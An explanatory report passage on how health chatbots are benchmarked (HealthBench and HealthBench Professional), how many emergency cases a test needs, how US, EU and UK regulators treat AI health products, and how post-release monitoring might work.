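OpenAI built a benchmark called HealthBench, released in 2025, to measure how well models reply to health questions. Fierce Healthcare's *OpenAI pushes further into healthcare with release of HealthBench* reports that it contains 5,000 conversations and that 262 physicians who had practised in 60 countries helped to build it. Language models generated some of the conversations, and others came from people trying to make a model fail. Grading takes four steps:

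1. The model receives a conversation that ends with a user's message, and writes the next reply.
2. Physicians have written a list of criteria for that conversation. A reply earns points for things it should do, such as advising an ambulance, and loses points for things it should not do, such as recommending a harmful dose.
3. Another language model reads the reply and decides which criteria it meets.
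4. The score is the reply's total points divided by the most it could have earned. The benchmark score is the average over all conversations.

An average of this kind can hide a missed emergency. For example, a reply to a message describing a possible stroke might be given 10 points for telling the user to call an ambulance, 5 for asking when the symptoms began and 5 for plain language. A badly worded reply that only tells the user to call an ambulance might save the person's life, but it would score 50%, the same as a clearly written reply that asks about timing and never mentions an ambulance.

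The Decoder's *OpenAI says its latest models outperform doctors in medical benchmark* reports that the grading model agreed with physicians about as well as physicians agreed with one another. In 2025, OpenAI's o3 scored 0.60, xAI's Grok 3 scored 0.54, and the August 2024 version of GPT-4o scored 0.32. OpenAI also found that o3 and GPT-4.1 did at least as well as physicians who replied to the same conversations. It acknowledged that doctors don't normally answer questions in this style, so the comparison may favour the models.

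LLMReference's *HealthBench* results page lists more recent scores for three models, between 55.8 and 57.0 out of 100. The first score comes from OpenAI's report on a preview of GPT-5.6. These scores are adjusted for length, because a long reply can meet more criteria simply by covering everything, so they aren't directly comparable with o3's score of 60.

The first model's unadjusted score, 55.6, was also below o3's. Its replies averaged only 1,764 characters, and it may have lost points by leaving out details that a worried reader wouldn't need, so the lower score doesn't show that its advice was worse.

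A successor, HealthBench Professional, uses tasks from clinicians' work instead of questions from the public. According to Wizwand, a site that collects benchmark results, OpenAI selected the examples from a pool of 15,079 so that those difficult for its recent models were about 3.5 times as common as in the pool. In about a third of the examples, physicians had tried to make a model fail. OpenAI also asked physicians in the relevant specialty to answer every task, with web access and no time limit.

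| HealthBench Professional, May 2026 | Score |
|---|---|
| MDIA v1.0.53, the highest listed | 62.7 |
| ChatGPT for Clinicians, running GPT-5.4 | 59.0 |
| GPT-5.4 alone | 48.1 |
| Physicians' own answers | 43.7 |

These scores come from Wizwand's *Medical Question Answering on HealthBench Professional*. Because OpenAI favoured difficult examples, a score of 59 doesn't mean that 41% of ordinary answers are wrong. Another weakness of the comparison with physicians is that GPT-5.4 graded the physicians' answers. If it also graded its own, it may have given higher scores to replies in its own style.

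Neither benchmark measures what real users decide after reading a reply, or what happens to them. The exam questions and simulated patients in the Oxford trial had the same weakness, and they predicted users' results poorly. HealthBench resembles real use more closely than an exam does, because its conversations can be vague and a model can earn points for asking a question. Repeating the Oxford trial with several models could show whether people make better decisions with the ones that score higher on HealthBench.

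### How many emergencies a test needs

A developer who wants to show that a chatbot seldom misses emergencies needs many different emergencies. If the true miss rate is p and the test contains n independent emergencies, the chance of seeing no misses at all is (1 − p)ⁿ. The 95% upper bound is the miss rate at which such a perfect result would happen only 5% of the time:

(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05, so p = 1 − 0.05^(1/n) ≈ 3/n

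The approximation works because the natural logarithm of 0.05 is very close to −3.

| Independent emergencies, none missed | 95% upper bound on the miss rate |
|---|---|
| 4 | 53% |
| 20 | 14% |
| 60 | 5% |
| 300 | 1% |
| 3,000 | 0.1% |

The two-sided intervals given earlier for skin apps are slightly wider, so zero misses in 20 melanomas was still compatible with a miss rate as high as 17%. If each illness counts as one case, the first row applies to ChatGPT Health's perfect results on four textbook emergencies.

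Even a chatbot that missed only 0.5% of emergencies, half the 1% limit, would have only about a 22% chance of a perfect score on 300 cases. A developer should therefore decide beforehand how many misses to allow and make the test larger to match. To show a miss rate below 1%, the test needs about 475 emergencies if it allows one miss, or 630 if it allows two.

The cases also have to be independent. In the four Mount Sinai emergency vignettes, answers to variants of the same vignette were so alike that 16 variants gave about as much information as 1.6 independent cases. A team would therefore need about 193 vignettes with 16 variants each, or about 3,100 replies, to learn as much as it would from one reply to each of 300 vignettes. This estimate is rough because it rests on four vignettes, but writing new cases is clearly a better use of a doctor's time than writing variants.

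Waiting for emergencies to appear would be slow. If one conversation in 200 concerned an emergency, a team would have to read 60,000 conversations to find 300. A more practical approach is to collect emergencies separately, from hospital records or patients' own accounts, and add a second set of 300 cases that aren't emergencies. With the second set, the team could measure a false-alarm rate of about 10% to within 3.4 percentage points. It could then combine the results from both sets at whatever prevalence seems realistic.

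The 300 emergencies test the model when it has the facts. People who describe the cases in their own words will make more mistakes, so a trial with users should compare them with a control group instead of trying to show a miss rate near zero. For example, 30% of people using their normal sources might choose too little care in an emergency, compared with 20% of people using the chatbot. A trial would need about 290 people per group to have an 80% chance of detecting that difference, or about 1,250 per group if the chatbot only reduced the rate to 25%. These figures assume that each person judges one emergency and that the emergencies vary.

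Participants can act out emergencies without risk. Studying people with real symptoms would be a better test, but the study should not delay emergency care. A clinician would have to watch each conversation and be ready to step in, as in the Boston study of AMIE.

**Adding subgroups.** If only 15 of the 300 emergencies involve people writing in a second language, catching all 15 is still consistent with a miss rate of up to 18% for that group. To claim a rate below 1%, a developer needs about 300 emergencies from the group, or 1,200 for four such groups. Smaller tests can still reveal a large failure, so a team that can't run the full test should publish each group's count and interval.

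Running each test case several times helps because a chatbot can give good advice the first time and bad advice the next. Suppose that for 10 of the 300 emergencies, the chatbot gives bad advice one time in ten. If the team runs each case once, it has a 35% chance of seeing no failures in those 10 cases. With five runs of each case, the chance falls to 0.5%. Repeated runs reveal cases where the advice is unstable, but they don't widen the range of emergencies tested.

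Chatbots should be retested after each update, on enough cases to detect rare failures. If an update made a chatbot miss 1% of emergencies, a test of 300 emergency cases would have a 95% chance of finding at least one miss, but a test of 20 would have only an 18% chance. Frequent retesting also produces false alarms. A chatbot that misses only 0.1% of emergencies would almost certainly fail at least once if it were tested on 300 new cases after each of 12 updates. A single miss should therefore lead to a larger test before anyone withdraws the update. Some cases should also stay private, because developers may train on published ones, as they could have done with the 2015 symptom-checker vignettes.

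Whether a 1% miss rate is low enough depends on values as well as statistics. If one in 1,000 of ChatGPT's roughly 8 million daily questions about symptoms or conditions concerned an emergency, a 1% rate would mean missing 80 of 8,000 emergencies a day. In the studies that Kopka and colleagues reviewed, laypeople without a tool missed about a third of emergencies, which would be more than 2,500 a day. The chatbot would be a great improvement if users followed its advice, but 80 people a day would still have a serious grievance.

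### Who has to run such a test

In the United States, whether an AI health product counts as a medical device depends largely on what the company says it is for. The law defines a medical device as something intended for diagnosing, treating or preventing disease, among other uses. OpenAI has said that ChatGPT Health "isn't intended for diagnosis or treatment", according to Healthcare Brew. If the FDA accepts that description, the company doesn't have to prove to the agency that the product's advice is safe before releasing it.

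A company's stated purpose for a product doesn't control how people use it. Nadkarni told Healthcare Brew that people will use it for diagnosis anyway, and that safety testing is needed to find out where it fails. The stated purpose doesn't necessarily settle the product's legal status either, because the company's other claims also count. OpenAI's statement that GPT-5.5 Instant is better at recognising when someone may need urgent care comes close to a claim about triage.

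In January 2026, the FDA issued two non-binding guidance documents on related kinds of software. *Clinical Decision Support Software* (2026) mainly concerns software for health professionals, some of which Congress has excluded from the definition of a device. To be excluded, the software must work from medical information, must not analyse medical images or signals, and must let the professional check the basis of its recommendations. The FDA doesn't think professionals can do this for urgent decisions, because they are unlikely to have time.

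Software that gives recommendations to patients or caregivers doesn't qualify for the exclusion, and the FDA says it meets the definition of a device. The agency also treats an ordinary photograph as a medical image if software analyses it for a medical purpose. Taken alone, these statements would seem to cover a chatbot that analyses a photo of a mole or tells someone to go to hospital.

MedTech Dive reported in September 2026 that commercial chatbots did not fall under the FDA's purview. The agency had authorised more than 1,500 devices with some AI in them, but none that used generative AI. One reason is that whether software counts as a medical device depends on its intended purpose. Another is that the FDA chooses not to enforce its requirements for some software that meets the definition.

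It is unclear where that leniency ends. *5 Key Takeaways from FDA's Revised Clinical Decision Support (CDS) Software Guidance* (2026), by the law firm Covington, notes that earlier drafts proposed leniency for certain consumer tools, but the FDA left this out of the final guidance in both 2022 and 2026. The January revision added no new policy on health chatbots or symptom checkers. The FDA planned to revise its separate policy on medical apps by the end of September 2026, and that revision might clarify which symptom checkers the agency will leave alone.

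A company might instead present its chatbot as a wellness product. FDA doesn't intend to examine low-risk products that only encourage a healthy lifestyle, such as sleep trackers (*General Wellness*, 2026). A product loses this status if it refers to specific diseases in a clinical way, recommends specific clinical action or offers a diagnosis. A wellness product may suggest seeing a professional about an unusual reading, as long as it doesn't name a disease or call the reading abnormal.

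The FDA wrote that last condition with sensors in mind, but it shows why the wellness policy is poorly suited to emergency advice. A useful reply to someone with signs of a stroke has to recommend a specific action immediately. The FDA also warns that a product covered by the policy isn't necessarily safe or effective.

US rules can be stricter for a narrow app than for a general-purpose chatbot. SkinVision claims to assess skin cancer, so it needs a pivotal trial before it can enter the US market. A chatbot can comment on the same photograph of a skin lesion without such a trial, as long as its maker doesn't offer it for assessing skin cancer.

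The FDA may eventually ask for tests much like those described above, though only for products that count as devices. In August 2026 it published a discussion paper on devices that use generative AI. In *Regulating a Moving Target*, Lenz (2026) explains that the FDA would judge risk by how independently the software acts and how serious a wrong output would be. Emergency advice would presumably rank high on seriousness, because a wrong answer can lead to a death.

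Developers would begin with benchmarks and then confirm the results in more realistic conditions. They might use past messages from real patients, actors trained to play patients, or a "shadow" trial in which the software runs but nobody acts on its output. The FDA has not decided how many cases such tests should include and has asked the public for suggestions. Lenz objects that the agency also hasn't explained how a developer should set a pass mark for software whose answers vary.

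The FDA's *Considerations for the Regulation of Generative AI-Enabled Medical Devices* states that it is for discussion only and is not intended to change policy. *How should the FDA regulate generative AI in medtech?* (Reuter, 2026) reports that patients, healthcare providers and companies sent hundreds of comments. The U.S. Chamber of Commerce, a business federation, supports the two measures of risk but wants the FDA to leave out software that doesn't meet the legal definition of a device (*Chamber Comments on FDA's Generative AI Medical Device Framework*, 2026). Luis Gil Abinader of Generation Patient, a non-profit for young adults with chronic conditions, told MedTech Dive that he wants more oversight of chatbots whether or not companies market them for health.

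The evidence in earlier sections supports Abinader's point that harm depends on how people use a chatbot, and millions use ordinary ChatGPT for health questions. But a rule that covered every product someone might ask about an illness would also cover search engines and general writing tools. Regulators could limit the burden by requiring tests only of products with many health users, or only for emergencies, where a wrong answer does the most damage.

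Under the EU's Medical Device Regulation, too, software counts as a medical device if its manufacturer intends it for a medical purpose, as shown by its labels, instructions and promotional material. This covers skin apps and symptom checkers sold for assessing illness, but generally not a chatbot whose developer makes no medical claims for it.

Britain's MHRA took a similar position in 2023, saying that general-purpose language models were unlikely to count as devices if their developers made no medical claims for them. British rules may change. An independent commission set out its proposals in MHRA's *National Commission into the Regulation of AI in Healthcare* (2026), and the government accepted all 44 on 6 October, according to Bone's *Government accepts all 44 recommendations from regulation of AI in healthcare report* (2026). Accepting them commits the government to a new approach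 to regulating AI devices, but doesn't by itself oblige anyone to test a chatbot.

For a general-purpose chatbot with no declared medical purpose, testing is left to developers who choose to do it and to outside researchers. The developers have the conversations and know which version of the chatbot produced them. Outside researchers have less reason to want a good result, but they may not have access to the product.

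### Monitoring after release

OpenAI has published benchmark scores with some new models and reports on how many people ask ChatGPT about health and when. Neither shows how often the chatbot misses an emergency in real use. But in October 2025 OpenAI estimated that about 0.15% of ChatGPT's weekly users had conversations with explicit signs of possible suicidal planning or intent, and that an update had reduced unsatisfactory replies in such conversations by about 65%. OpenAI made both estimates itself, using its own definition of a satisfactory reply. It could publish similar figures for chest pain, stroke and asthma.

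Missed emergencies are hard to find in ordinary conversations. A developer would probably use software to pick out conversations that look urgent and ask doctors to review them. But the software may also miss an emergency that the chatbot failed to recognise, so doctors would have to review a random sample of the remaining conversations too. Skin-app studies that biopsied only suspicious lesions had the same problem.

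The sample would have to be large. If doctors read 10,000 randomly chosen conversations that the software had not flagged and found no missed emergencies, the true rate could still be 0.03%. At 8 million conversations a day, that would be about 2,400 missed emergencies daily. Doctors would also have to judge from the text alone, because the developer seldom learns what happened to the user. Some users could agree to a follow-up message a few days later, though those who became seriously ill might be the least likely to reply.

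The FDA is considering several kinds of monitoring for generative AI devices, including regular benchmark tests, clinician reviews of sampled outputs and checks for declining performance. It may also accept more uncertainty before release if a company monitors its product closely afterwards. Lenz writes that the FDA has made similar offers for other devices but has been reluctant to follow through. A pilot programme called TEMPO already lets some companies collect real-world data without prior authorisation. One participant, Limbic, provides cognitive behavioural therapy by telephone with an AI voice agent.

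Many health products run on a model that another company built, so the product's advice can change when that company updates the model. Katten's *FDA Seeks Public Feedback on Regulatory Approach for Generative AI* notes that monitoring may therefore have to cover the underlying model as well as the product. The FDA has proposed letting developers of such models voluntarily give it technical information in confidence. This information would help the agency assess a product, but patients and outside researchers would not see it.

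Kayla Cristales, a lawyer at Haynes Boone, told MedTech Dive that the FDA may rely heavily on companies for updates about their own devices. Kellie Owens, a medical ethicist at New York University, thinks the seller is responsible for making sure a product keeps working well, but said that in her experience "that's not always happening".
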